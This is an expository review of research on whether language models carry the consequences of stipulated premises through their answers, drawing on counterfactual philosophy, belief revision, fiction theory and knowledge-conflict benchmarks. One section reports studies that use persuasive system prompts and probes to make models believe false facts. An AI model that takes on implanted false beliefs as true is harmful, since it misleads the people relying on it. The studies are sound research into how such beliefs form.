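# Whether language models propagate the consequences of facts stipulated in context

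## What it means for a stipulated fact to propagate

Someone who asks a language model "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" is asking it to reason from a statement that contradicts its training. A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue whatever text it receives. The text a person types in is the prompt. The statement that Paris is in Italy is a stipulated fact, or premise, which means the model is to treat it as true whether or not it is.

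Nothing in the prompt gives the tower's country, yet that country should change along with the city's. A fact of this kind, unstated but different if the premise holds, is a consequence of the premise. A premise propagates when the model changes the consequences as well as the stated fact. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, use the question to introduce their experiments on this ability. The right answer is Italy, and reaching it by reasoning takes five steps:

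1. Accept the premise that Paris is in Italy.
2. Recall that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, which the prompt leaves out.
3. Set aside the remembered fact that Paris is in France.
4. Join the two facts that remain: the tower is in Paris, and Paris is in Italy.
5. Leave alone whatever the premise has no bearing on. Marseille is still in France, and the tower is still made of iron.

Yamin and colleagues use "contextual override" to mean suppressing the old fact, and "selective retrieval" to mean continuing to use facts that the premise doesn't change. The two are in tension. A model that relies on memory throughout answers France, but if it discards memory throughout, it loses the link between the tower and Paris and can't work out an answer.

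*Better Think Thrice* (2026), a paper on counterfactual questions in general, divides the task into two broader parts, recognising that the premise has changed and reasoning coherently under the new one. It also argues that models are likely to struggle with counterfactual questions because training data record what happened in the actual world, so models learn from factual cases and have to extrapolate to counterfactual ones. This is a simplification, since training text also includes novels, thought experiments and alternate histories, though probably few in which Paris is in Italy.

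### Weights, context and triples

A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. The strengths of these connections are the model's weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network predicts text well, and after that they stay fixed in ordinary use. What the model has learned about Paris and France is stored in the weights and is usually called parametric knowledge. The context is the model's current input, meaning the prompt and any conversation before it, up to a maximum length. Information in the context is called contextual knowledge. When the two differ, as they do about Paris, the result is a knowledge conflict.

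To produce an answer, a language model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from other positions' lists to the list at each position, giving more weight to the more relevant ones. A second operation then transforms each list separately. After the last layer, the model uses the list at the final position to compute a probability for every possible next token.

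In the Paris question, attention can carry "Italy" from the start of the prompt to the position where the model produces its answer. The tower's location has to come from the weights, which also still encode that Paris is in France because a prompt doesn't change them. Both countries can therefore affect the model's scores for the next token, and nothing in the basic design guarantees that "Italy" will score higher than "France".

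Researchers often write facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Eiffel Tower, located in, Paris) and (Paris, country, France). In a diagram each subject and object becomes a point and each relation an arrow, and the whole diagram is a knowledge graph. The stipulation redirects one arrow:

(Paris, country, France) → (Paris, country, Italy)

Answering the question about the tower then requires following two arrows, from the tower to Paris and from Paris to Italy. This makes it a two-hop question. Paris is its bridge entity, the middle term that connects the two hops but doesn't appear in the answer.

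*Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) formally defines how changing one fact affects others. Let K be the set of triples that represent a model's knowledge, and let δ be a change to one of them. The ripple effect R(δ) is the set of triples that the model must add, alter or delete in K to reflect the world after the change. The size of that set, |R(δ)|, is the severity of the change. Moving Rome to France is a severe change, since the Colosseum would then be in France too and the city's language might also change. Giving the musician Prince an extra sibling affects far fewer triples.

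Researchers use the graph to keep track of facts, but the network contains no table of triples. They usually test whether a model has a given fact by asking for the object in several phrasings. If a model never learned where the tower stands, it cannot update the location to Italy, and its wrong answer would show ignorance rather than a failure to propagate. Cohen and colleagues therefore keep only the test questions that a model answered correctly before the change.

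It also matters where the premise falls on the path. Yamin and colleagues contrast the tower question with one that puts Paris in Spain and asks what language people speak in Paris. The premise and the question there both name Paris, so the premise is plainly relevant. In the tower question, the model has to connect the tower to Paris before the premise becomes relevant. In their third case, which puts New York in Canada and asks about the Eiffel Tower, the right answer is still France because the premise has no bearing on the question.

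If the tower question is asked alone, a model could copy "Italy" from the prompt without recalling anything about the tower. A model can't answer the language question by copying, because "Spanish" is not in the prompt (although whether Parisians would change their language is one of several disputes about which facts a premise should change). The New York question detects copying directly, because a model that copies would answer "Canada".

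### Kinds of outcome

Suppose a prompt says that Paris is in Italy and then asks which country each of these is in: Paris, the Eiffel Tower, the Louvre (a museum in Paris), and Marseille (a port on the Mediterranean coast of France). The pattern of answers shows which of six outcomes occurred.

| Outcome | Paris | Eiffel Tower | Louvre | Marseille |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | France | France | France | France |
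| Repetition of the stated fact only | Italy | France | France | France |
| Partial update | Italy | Italy | France | France |
| Full propagation | Italy | Italy | Italy | France |
| Over-propagation | Italy | Italy | Italy | Italy |
| Refusal to say | Italy | "Unknown" | "Unknown" | France |

If the test included only the question about Paris, every row except the first would pass. If it included only the question about the tower, more rows would fail, but a partial update, full propagation and a model that has moved the whole of France would all give the same answer. Whether propagation counts as full also depends on the questions in the test. A fifth question, about Notre-Dame, might show that a model in the fourth row belongs in the third. Real answers may also fit none of the rows, since a model could move Marseille to Italy while leaving the Louvre in France.

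Yamin and colleagues describe two recurring failures that correspond roughly to the extremes. In context-ignoring, the model relies on stored facts instead of the prompt. In context-overfitting, it follows the prompt blindly, even where the premise is irrelevant.

Refusal should have its own row because it can be common. Cohen and colleagues gave several models changed facts in prompts that began "Imagine that", then sorted samples of the wrong answers into three groups: "no effect", where the old fact came back; "abstaining", where the model wrote something like "unknown"; and "noise", where it gave unrelated text or a wrong object, which in the tower example could be "Belgium". For LLaMA 7B, a small model from 2023, abstentions made up 71% of 200 sampled failures, and the old fact came back in only 11%. These are shares of failures, so they do not give the model's overall abstention rate.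 But counting only how often the old fact, such as "France", came back would miss most of this model's failures.

A model is sometimes right to abstain. If a prompt stipulates that Paris is in Italy, nobody can say who the city's mayor would be. But abstaining is a failure if the question is which country the Eiffel Tower is in, because the answer follows from the premise and one remembered fact, that the tower is in Paris.

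### Repeating, reasoning and believing

If a prompt stipulates that Paris is in Italy, a model that answers "Italy" when asked where Paris is may only be repeating the prompt. Reasoning from the premise means using it to answer a question whose answer the prompt does not state. Believing the premise would mean treating it like a fact learned in training, including when someone disputes it.

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in which reasoning and belief diverged. Their main model was Meta's Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, released in late 2024. One of their false facts was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. A second model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts (standing instructions that precede a conversation), and the researchers kept the most effective. They then set tasks that involved the fact indirectly, such as writing code for a smart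 oven, describing safety protocols in a commercial bakery, and estimating a bakery's equipment maintenance budget. Under prompting, the model used all but the most blatantly false facts in such tasks and carried them into reasoning several steps away.

The model's answers aligned substantially less with the false facts when the instructions told it to answer from common sense and first principles, and it often abandoned those facts when a second model argued against it over four turns. So a model can work out the consequences of a premise well and still give up the premise under pressure.

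Evidence from inside the network is more mixed. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read the network's internal numbers, to tell true statements from false ones. Probes trained on general knowledge mostly classed the prompted falsehoods as true and the facts they replaced as false. Stricter probes, trained on a mixture of implanted and ordinary facts in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, did separate prompted falsehoods from true statements. The researchers caution that a detectable difference doesn't necessarily mean the model disbelieves the falsehoods.

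Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, worked mainly with Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. In one prompt, they told the model that New York City is the capital of Canada and is in the Himalayas, then asked roughly how many metres above sea level Canada's capital is. When the unmodified model followed the false fact on questions like this, it almost always cited the prompt as its source. In a separate run over 80 false facts, it followed the fact in 30% of responses, and in 8% of responses it did so without citing the prompt.

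They also translated the activity of the middle layers into words. Words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared far more often when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. The unmodified model did not write as if the fact were true, so the researchers measured this activity over text that a retrained version had written. Measuring it over the prompt alone gave similar results.

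Sutradhar and Roger score any mention of the prompt as a failure because they want the model to believe the prompt's claims. Someone asking a hypothetical question doesn't have that aim. The answer "In that case the tower would be in Italy" fully propagates the premise while keeping it separate from real geography, which is arguably better than an answer that doesn't distinguish the two. Propagation requires the model to reason from the premise but not to believe it, though belief may affect how long the model keeps to the premise once someone argues against it.

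### Where models need the ability

Hypothetical questions are the clearest case. A question of this type might ask what would have happened if smartphones had never been widely adopted. *The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) collects 220 hypothetical questions from sources including forums on alternate history and worldbuilding. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six leading models, with 64.62 points out of 100. The score measures much besides propagation, because half of it rates whether an answer's text supports each causal link and half rates the answer against a checklist for the question.

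Wang and colleagues checked answers that scored below 60 for "premise drift", or departure from the stated premise. They found it in 14.5% of these answers from GPT-5.5 and 38.8% of those from Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Strong recent models do sometimes depart from the premise, but in every model they tested, weak answers more often had gaps in the causal chain between premise and outcome.

The same requirement applies to fiction, over a longer stretch of text. A novelist who moves Paris to Italy will want the flags on its ministries to be Italian in chapter twenty as well as in chapter one, but gains nothing if the model believes that Paris is really in Italy.

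When a prompt reports news from after the model's training data ends, the premise is true and the user wants the model to treat it as true. For example, Lionel Messi left Paris Saint-Germain for Inter Miami in 2023. A model whose training ended earlier has to learn the new club from the prompt, and it should then also revise the league he plays in and probably the country he lives in. Cohen and colleagues use this example, and they built 2,000 of their test cases from facts added or changed in Wikidata, a public database of triples, in the 250 days after July 2022.

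Some news adds a fact without contradicting a stored one. If the news is about a newly founded company, for example, the model has no earlier headquarters to override, and the task is to connect the new fact to older ones. Here too a model may decline to answer. In the study by Slocum and colleagues, the unmodified Llama 3.3 refused about half the time when asked open questions about events after its training, saying that they were too recent for it to know about. That reply is sensible when the prompt contains no news, but once the prompt supplies the missing fact, it fails for the same reason as answering "unknown" in the Eiffel Tower example.

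## Which facts should change when a premise is stipulated

Testing whether a model propagates a premise requires deciding which other facts should change, and for some premises this is hard. If the Eiffel Tower is stipulated to be in Rome, then it is clearly in Italy. It is less clear whether the World's Fair for which Gustave Eiffel's company built the tower was also in Rome, or whether a visitor to Paris in 1950 would have seen the tower there.

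The sentence fits several situations. Engineers might have taken the tower apart last year and rebuilt it in Rome. It might have been built there in 1889 and never moved. Or the sentence might belong to a logic puzzle about matching monuments to cities, where the names are only labels and could be replaced with "Monument A" and "City 3". The table shows which of ten facts change in the first two situations, which concern the real tower. "By default" marks a fact that the premise gives no reason to change, although it plausibly could.

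| Fact | Actual answer | Tower moved last year | Tower always in Rome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of the tower | France | Italy | Italy |
| Nearest river | Seine | Tiber, or its tributary the Aniene | Tiber or Aniene |
| Height | 330 m | 330 m | 330 m by default |
| Designers | Koechlin and Nouguier, engineers at Eiffel's company | Same | Same by default |
| Year of completion | 1889 | 1889 | 1889 by default |
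| Occasion for building it | World's Fair in Paris | Same | Open |
| City where it stood in 1950 | Paris | Paris | Rome |
| Tallest structure in Paris | The tower | Montparnasse Tower | Montparnasse Tower by default |
| Most-visited monument in Paris with an entry fee | The tower | Some other monument | Some other monument |
| Country of the Louvre | France | France | France |

None of the ten facts changes in the puzzle, because the puzzle isn't about the real tower. But the puzzle can have consequences of its own. If its rules allow only one monument per city and the tower is in Rome, the Colosseum can't also be there, which wouldn't follow from moving the real tower to Rome.

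### Background facts and the closest world

Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through counterfactual conditionals, sentences of the form "if A were the case, C would be the case". Nelson Goodman proposed in 1947 that such a sentence is true when A, the laws of nature and a suitable set of true background statements together entail C. The hard part is the word "suitable". Each of these arguments adds one true statement to the premise:

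- The tower is in Rome, and Rome is in Italy. So the tower is in Italy.
- The tower is in Rome, and the tower is in France. So Rome is in France.

Both background statements are true, and each is consistent with the premise. Logic alone gives no reason to prefer the argument that the tower would be elsewhere to the argument that Rome would be. Goodman proposed admitting only background statements that are "cotenable" with A, meaning roughly that they would not be false if A were true. But deciding what would be false if A were true requires evaluating another counterfactual, so the definition is circular, as Goodman recognised.

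Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis avoided the circle by comparing possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. On their accounts the conditional is true if C holds in the world or worlds most like ours in which A holds. Bonanno (2024), in *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision*, writes this with a selection function f. Given a world s and a premise A, f(s, A) is the set of A-worlds closest to s, and

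"if A, then C" is true at s exactly when C is true at every world in f(s, A).

A world where one tower stands in a different place is closer to ours than a world where Rome is French, so the tower ends up in Italy. Stalnaker assumed that there is always a single closest world, while Lewis allowed ties. Ties help with the ninth row of the table. If the Arc de Triomphe becomes the most-visited paid monument in one of the closest worlds and the Sainte-Chapelle does in another, then on Lewis's account it is true that some other monument would come first, but not true that the Arc de Triomphe would or that the Sainte-Chapelle would.

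None of this helps without a way to measure closeness. In 1979 Lewis proposed an order of priorities:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the laws of nature.
2. Keep the largest possible region of space and time in which every particular fact matches the actual world exactly.
3. Avoid even small, local violations of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate similarity in particular facts.

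On this ranking, the closest world is one where the tower was moved to Rome. Its history matches ours exactly until fairly recently, when a small departure, such as an official in Paris deciding to sell, sets off the events that bring the tower to Rome. The departure can't come too late, since moving thousands of tonnes of iron overnight would take a large violation of the laws of nature. But it can come long after 1889, so the tower still stood in Paris in 1950. Under the fourth priority, a replica of the tower in Paris would add little or nothing to a world's closeness.

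The always-in-Rome column requires reasoning from the present to the past: if the tower were in Rome today, its builders would have chosen Rome. Philosophers call this a backtracking counterfactual. Lewis held that such counterfactuals are usually false if the earlier event didn't actually happen, as Pruss (2003) explains in *David Lewis's Counterfactual Arrow of Time*. But they can seem true in some contexts. Suppose a man stands at a high window with no net below. It seems true that he would be hurt if he jumped. But a friend who knows how careful he is might reply that he would jump only if there were a net, and so would be fine. The friend keeps the man's character fixed and changes an earlier fact. Similarly, a speaker who assumes that monuments don't move keeps that assumption fixed and changes where the tower was built.

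Even Lewis's default has critics, because it requires a small miracle. If the laws of nature are deterministic, two worlds with the same laws that differ now must have differed at every earlier moment. According to *Counterfactuals and temporal direction*, the closest world must therefore either have a different past all the way back or break one of our laws. Lewis accepted the broken law. Holguín and Teitel (2024), in *On the Plurality of Counterfactuals*, argue that this whole debate ignores how far the meaning of a counterfactual varies with context. If they are right, the sentence about Rome has no single set of consequences for a model to find unless a context is given.

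### Intervening on one variable

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a different method, which starts from a diagram of causes. An equation determines each variable's value from its direct causes. To suppose that a variable X has a new value x, one deletes the equation for X, sets X to x and recalculates the variables that depend on it. Pearl calls this an intervention and writes it do(X = x). The effects of X can change, but its causes stay the same.

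A very small model of the tower has four variables:

fair = Paris  
first site = fair  
site today = first site  
country today = country of (site today)

The premise could then mean any of three things.

| Supposition | Fair | First site | Site today | Country today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Paris | Paris | Paris | France |
| do(site today = Rome) | Paris | Paris | Rome | Italy |
| do(first site = Rome) | Paris | Rome | Rome | Italy |
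| do(fair = Rome) | Rome | Rome | Rome | Italy |

If we intervene on the tower's current site, the tower was built in Paris and later moved to Rome. If we intervene on its first site, Eiffel's company oddly builds the centrepiece of a Paris fair more than 1,000 kilometres from the fair. Most people would probably find it more natural to move the fair too, or to give the tower another purpose, but the intervention gives no reason to do either. Pearl's method gives definite answers once someone has drawn the diagram and picked the variable. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome" specifies neither a diagram nor a variable, and only the tower's current site and country are the same whichever variable one picks.

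### Correcting a belief or tracking a change

Logicians distinguish between belief revision and belief update, which match two columns of the first table. Revision applies when new information corrects someone's picture of a world that has stayed the same, and update applies when the world itself may have changed. In 1985, Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson gave the standard rules for revision, usually called the AGM rules after their initials. Boutilier (1994) credits Winslett with pointing out in 1988 that these rules suit a changing world badly, and Katsuno and Mendelzon then published separate rules for update.

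Let K be the set of sentences that a person believes, together with everything that follows from them logically, and let φ be the new information. ¬φ means "not φ", K ∗ φ is the revised set, and K ⋄ φ is the updated set. Bonanno lists the two sets of rules in a common notation, and most of them coincide or nearly so. One important difference is:

Revising a belief set K by a premise φ keeps every belief in K if K does not contain ¬φ (K ⊆ K ∗ φ). Updating K by φ leaves K unchanged if K already contains φ (K ⋄ φ = K).

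Under revision, a person keeps all their old beliefs if the new information is consistent with them. The update rule guarantees this only if the person already believed the new information.

Bonanno's example has two closed rooms, A and B, each with a light that a motion sensor turns on. Someone outside believes that the lights are either both on or both off. If a camera shows that B's light is on, and nobody has entered either room, the person should revise and conclude that A's light is on too. If instead the person watches a robot go into room B, the robot may have turned on B's light, so the person should update. In Katsuno and Mendelzon's formal account, updating means changing each possibility as little as the information requires. "Both on" stays as it is and "both off" becomes "only B on", so A's light may be on or off.

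"You are mistaken, it's in Rome" requires a revision of beliefs about the tower. The tower hasn't moved, so it was in Rome in 1950 too. "They've put it in Rome" requires an update, because the tower has moved, and the belief about where it was in 1950 should not change.

The formal rules settle less than these examples suggest. Anyone who knows where the tower stands has beliefs that contradict the premise, so neither of the two conditions above applies. Both sets of rules even allow a person to drop every old belief and keep only what follows logically from the new sentence. That person would believe that the tower is in Rome but have no view on which country Rome is in. Ruling this out requires ranking beliefs by how readily they should be given up, which is the problem of closeness again. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, note that philosophers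 have tried many standards for deciding which beliefs to give up but have not agreed on one.

The distinction between revision and update is disputed. *A Knowledge Based Framework for Belief Change Part II* (1994) argues that update depends on several strong assumptions that may limit its use in artificial intelligence. Bonanno defines both operations using conditionals, so the new beliefs are whatever the person already believed would be true if φ were true. Under this definition, the operations differ only in two properties, which revision has in a stronger form. He argues that this casts doubt on the usual interpretation of both operations as responses to new information. That doubt matters little for a stipulated premise, because a person can work out what would follow from φ without coming to believe it.

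### What carries over into a story

The same question arises for a novel in which the tower stands in Rome, since no novel lists everything that is true in it. Ryan (1980) proposed the principle of minimal departure, under which readers take the world of a story to be as close as possible to the reality they know. Lewis's "Truth in Fiction" starts from the idea that a storyteller pretends to report known facts. On this account, roughly, a claim is true in the story if it holds in the closest worlds where someone really tells that story as known fact.

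One of Lewis's versions measures closeness to the actual world, and another measures closeness to the world as the author's community believed it to be. Kendall Walton named the corresponding rules the reality principle and the mutual belief principle. In Walton's example, a storyteller in a society that thinks the earth is flat tells a story that ends with a ship sailing past the horizon. The ship sails on under the reality principle but falls off the edge under the mutual belief principle, as the original audience would have concluded.

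The designers in the first table are a milder case. Many people believe that Gustave Eiffel designed the tower himself, though Maurice Koechlin and Émile Nouguier drew up the original design. In a novel that never mentions the matter, the reality principle makes Koechlin and Nouguier the designers. If the belief about Eiffel is common enough among the author's public, the mutual belief principle makes him the designer instead.

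In *The Real Foundation of Fictional Worlds*, Friend objects to both principles as general rules. Relying on shared beliefs leaves too many facts unsettled, and a reader who wanted to know about an event behind a Tudor novel would have to poll the public instead of consulting a history. It would also make slavery just in any story from a society that thought it was. The reality principle doesn't account for genre conventions. A dragon in a fantasy about knights breathes fire, even though a world with no fire-breathing animals would be closer to ours. The principle also requires the reader to work out what the whole world would be like if the story's events occurred, which nobody could do for *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, where mice commissioned the earth as a supercomputer.

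Friend instead defends a starting assumption that everything true in reality is true in the story unless the work excludes it. Exclusions are local, so a reader can give up ordinary astronomy in *Hitchhiker's* and still explain the characters' behaviour by ordinary psychology. In the tower example, a reader can assume that the Louvre is still in France and the tower is still 330 metres tall without working out how 130 years with the tower would have changed Rome.

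Some questions have no answer even then. Friend's example is the colour of Gulliver's eyes, which Swift leaves open as far as she knows. A reader may imagine them brown or blue, but neither is true in the story. Ryan, in *Possible Worlds and Cognition*, thinks that a reader absorbed in *Macbeth* assumes Lady Macbeth had a definite number of children and treats that number as missing information. The philosopher Nicholas Wolterstorff held that there is no number to know. On either view, a model asked which street in Rome the tower stands on should not answer confidently.

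### What readers do

Friend describes an experiment in which the psychologists Weisberg and Goodstein (2009) tested how far people follow such rules. Participants read three short stories, ranging from realistic to very unrealistic, and judged whether certain true statements also held in the world of each story. The statements had no bearing on the plots. They included mathematical facts ("2+2=4"), scientific facts ("People have hearts"), social conventions (it's rude to pick one's nose) and facts that could easily have been otherwise, such as which city is the capital of the United States.

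In the realistic story, participants accepted about three quarters of the mathematical and scientific truths. In the other two stories, they accepted mathematical truths at the same rate but only about half of the scientific ones. Even in the least realistic story, they accepted more than a quarter of the conventions. So people start from reality and retain the less contingent facts more readily, as Friend's view would suggest. But they are far from unanimous. Even for the realistic story, participants did not accept these basic mathematical and scientific truths in about a quarter of their answers, so human judgement is a rough standard for marking a model.

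The statements had nothing to do with the plots, so the experiment tested only which facts people leave unchanged. In *Verification of Statements about Story Worlds That Deviate from Normal Conceptions of Time*, Graesser, Kassler and colleagues (1998) tested which facts people change. College students read chapters from Alan Lightman's novel *Einstein's Dreams*, each about a village where time works differently, for instance by running backwards. They then judged whether statements were true in that village. By Friend's account, most readers were accurate about inferences that fit ordinary time. Only readers with literary training had any success with inferences that depended on the altered time, and those with little such training did no better than chance. The less trained readers had been given the premise and could follow a story, yet they couldn't reliably derive the premise's consequences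 when it changed something as basic as the direction of time.

Readers make ordinary inferences much more easily. In experiments from 1992 that Friend also cites, Gernsbacher, Goldsmith and Robertson had people read a story about Tom, who takes money from the till in the shop where his friend Joe works. Tom later hears that Joe has lost his job over it. The text never mentions guilt, but people read a later sentence faster when it referred to Tom's guilt than when it referred to his pride. To check that the sentence itself hadn't prompted the inference, the researchers had other participants pronounce a printed word after the story. They too were quicker when the word matched the unstated emotion.

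### Why the right answer can be underdetermined

Hase and colleagues discuss these difficulties in model editing, which usually means changing a language model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a question. They argue that researchers have not defined what an edited model should output. Most of their argument concerns what should follow from a new fact, so it also applies to a premise in a prompt.

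A new fact often fits many possible worlds. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau were compatriots, both might be American, both Canadian, or both from some third country, so it is unclear what probability a model should give to "Obama is American". Such cases are not rare, because denying a true statement usually has this effect. If the British prime minister no longer lived at 10 Downing Street, there would be several other places they might live and little reason to prefer one. For the same reason, "the Eiffel Tower is not in Paris" is a much worse premise than "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome".

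Which facts should change also depends on background beliefs, since two people with different beliefs can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. A surprising answer from a model may therefore reflect a faulty inference or unusual background beliefs, and a tester can't tell which without checking what else the model accepts. Some premises would change so much that no one can work out their consequences. If the moon were made of cheese, for example, it is unclear whether the Apollo missions would have brought back cheese and reported it as rock. Hase and colleagues point out that researchers might most want to use these extreme cases to test whether a model will accept any change at all.

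The difficulty remains when people write the answer key. Suppose biologists discover a new species and report only that it is a vertebrate. Few people know enough to say how likely it is to be venomous, and experts could reasonably disagree. If the answers fall into two clusters, their average represents nobody's opinion.

Their last relevant complaint is that edits lack context. A typical edit pairs "The Space Needle is in" with "London" and gives no source, evidence or surrounding conversation. A prompt has an advantage here over an edit to the weights, because its writer can add "since last year", "in this novel" or "according to the city council". A few such words are enough to choose between the columns of the first table, though they don't help with the moon example.

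Hase and colleagues also showed that a right answer does exist when someone fixes the dependencies in advance. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about an artificial world, using names and properties from Wikidata, and trained a small model of 83 million parameters (adjustable weights) on it from scratch. In this world some properties made others more likely. A person's place of education, for example, affected their probable occupation. A statistical model that counted the same data then gave the exact probability that an ideal reasoner should assign after an edit:

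P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation | school) × P(school), summed over all schools.

The researchers also specified how much evidence each edit carried, so the reasoner didn't have to treat it as certain. They had an exact answer key only because they had built the world themselves. In one case, they changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The language model learned the new school but did not update the occupation. Across all the cases where an edit should have changed the answer to a dependent question, the model gave the edited fact correctly 100% of the time and the dependent fact 1% of the time. The model was tiny, and the researchers edited it by lightly retraining its weights, so this result doesn't show how a large model handles a premise in a prompt.

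### What any reading requires

Some of the correct answers are fixed for a premise such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome." If the sentence is about the real tower and its present site, then the tower is in Italy and is no longer the tallest structure in Paris, and the Louvre is still in France. These answers depend only on the premise and on facts that no one would sensibly give up to accommodate it, such as Rome being in Italy. A model that gets them wrong is mistaken under every theory above that ranks departures from reality.

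Suppose a prompt stipulates that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The question of where the tower stood in 1950 has no right answer until the prompt specifies whether the tower was moved or was always in Rome. Other questions remain open even then, such as why the tower was built if it was always in Rome, or which monument is the most visited in Paris without it. A test that accepts only one answer to these questions measures how well the model guesses what the tester had in mind. Benchmarks that draw on knowledge graphs settle many such cases with fixed rules, which make scoring possible but aren't necessarily correct.

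Even when a premise allows more than one defensible answer, a model can be wrong by contradicting itself. Given the premise that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, a model can defensibly answer either that the tower stood in Paris in 1950 or that it has always been in Rome, but not both in the same conversation. To catch this error, a tester has to compare the model's answers with one another, but doesn't have to decide which history the premise was meant to imply.

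## Whether the model accepts the premise over what it remembers

Before a model can work out the consequences of a premise, it has to accept the premise. If a prompt places Paris in Italy and asks which country Paris is in, the model only has to repeat the prompt, but it may still answer "France" from memory.

Much of the evidence on this step comes from work on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and adds them to the prompt. Developers of these systems need to know what a model does when a document contradicts what it learned in training. The results may not fully apply to stipulated premises, because giving a model a document isn't the same as asking it to suppose something.

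### How researchers measure the conflict

The standard experiment has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question without any supporting text, and record its answer.
2. Write a passage that supports a different answer.
3. Put the passage before the question and ask again.
4. Count how often the model gives the remembered answer, the passage's answer, or something else.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) took passages that contained the answer to a question and replaced every mention of the answer with another name, usually a random one of the same type. In one altered passage, the United States declared war on Taiwan in April 1917. When asked whom the United States fought in the First World War, the model still answered "Germany".

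They summarised the results with the memorisation ratio:

M_R = p_o / (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of questions for which the model gives the original answer, and p_s is the share for which it gives the substitute. A ratio of 0 means the model never gives the original answer, and a ratio of 1 means it never gives the substitute.

The ratio ignores answers that are neither the old one nor the new one. If a model gives the old answer to 20 questions out of 100, the new answer to 40 and unrelated answers to the rest, its ratio is 33%, although it used the passage correctly less than half the time. The ratio would also ignore replies of "unknown", which were common when Cohen and colleagues put "Imagine that" before a changed fact. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that a low ratio can simply mean that the model never knew the original answer. Longpre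 and colleagues kept only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passage, which shows that the model could find the answer in the passage but not that it remembered the answer.

### From stubborn models to receptive ones

Longpre and colleagues trained T5, a Google model, further on question-answering datasets and tested it on altered examples. After training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with Wikipedia passages, the model gave the original answer on up to 20% of them. After training on questions about news articles, the figure reached 75%. The memorisation ratio also rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion, on questions from the training data and on new questions whose answers had appeared there.

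Much of this reliance on memory came from the extra training. In one comparison, the memorisation ratio was 29.5% on the training questions but only 1.5% on new questions with unfamiliar answers. When the researchers added altered passages to the training data, the ratio on the training questions fell to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) also found little memorisation in a model trained with several passages per question, with a ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions. A model can therefore learn to rely on passages or ignore them, depending on how useful they were in training.

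Substitution also produces odd passages. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a passage stating that London is the capital of the USA and has the Washington Monument. ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The rest of the sentence still pointed to the original answer, so the passage itself contained some evidence against the change.

To remove such clues, the researchers asked each of eight models a question and had it explain its answer. ChatGPT then wrote a passage from scratch supporting a different answer, and a separate model checked that each passage supported its answer. The researchers also showed each model its own explanation and dropped the question if the model then changed its answer. In one dataset, this happened on 3.9% of questions for GPT-4 and 16.6% for Vicuna-33B, a smaller open model. They kept questions that a model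 had got wrong, because a mistaken memory can compete with a passage just as a correct one can.

Given text with substituted names, the models mostly kept to their remembered answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. When a coherent passage was the only evidence, they readily accepted the new answer. But when the prompt also included a passage that agreed with their memory, they tended to favour that passage. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias.

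A passage can also be coherent but implausible. When Longpre and colleagues replaced a date or number with a name, T5 gave the original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. *Task Matters* (2025) likewise found that models relied more on memory when the passage was less plausible. This could be a problem for hypothetical questions, whose premises are often deliberately implausible.

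In *ClashEval* (2024), GPT-4o and Claude Opus each used the passage's answer 90% of the time when the passage was right and the model's memory was wrong. When the memory was right and the passage was wrong, Claude Opus gave the passage's answer 31% of the time, compared with 61% for GPT-4o and 63% for the older, weaker GPT-3.5.

### Results from 2026

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each prompt included one false sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." (Gus Trikonis directed this little-known film.) In one condition, the sentence came before the question. In another, the conversation began with the model's own earlier answer, and the user then presented the sentence as coming from a new source that disagreed. Two further conditions used 100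 of the questions. One told the model to use only the document, and the other told it to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model gave the false sentence's answer.

| Model | Sentence alone | After its own answer | "Only the document" | "Your own knowledge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
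| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The first column overstates how often the models set aside something they knew. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the questions correctly and Claude 52%, so on many questions they had no correct memory to override. But in a single-message variant that reminded GPT-5.5 of its earlier answer, it adopted the false answer on 98.2% of the questions it had got right. So for that model, not knowing the correct answer doesn't explain most of the effect.

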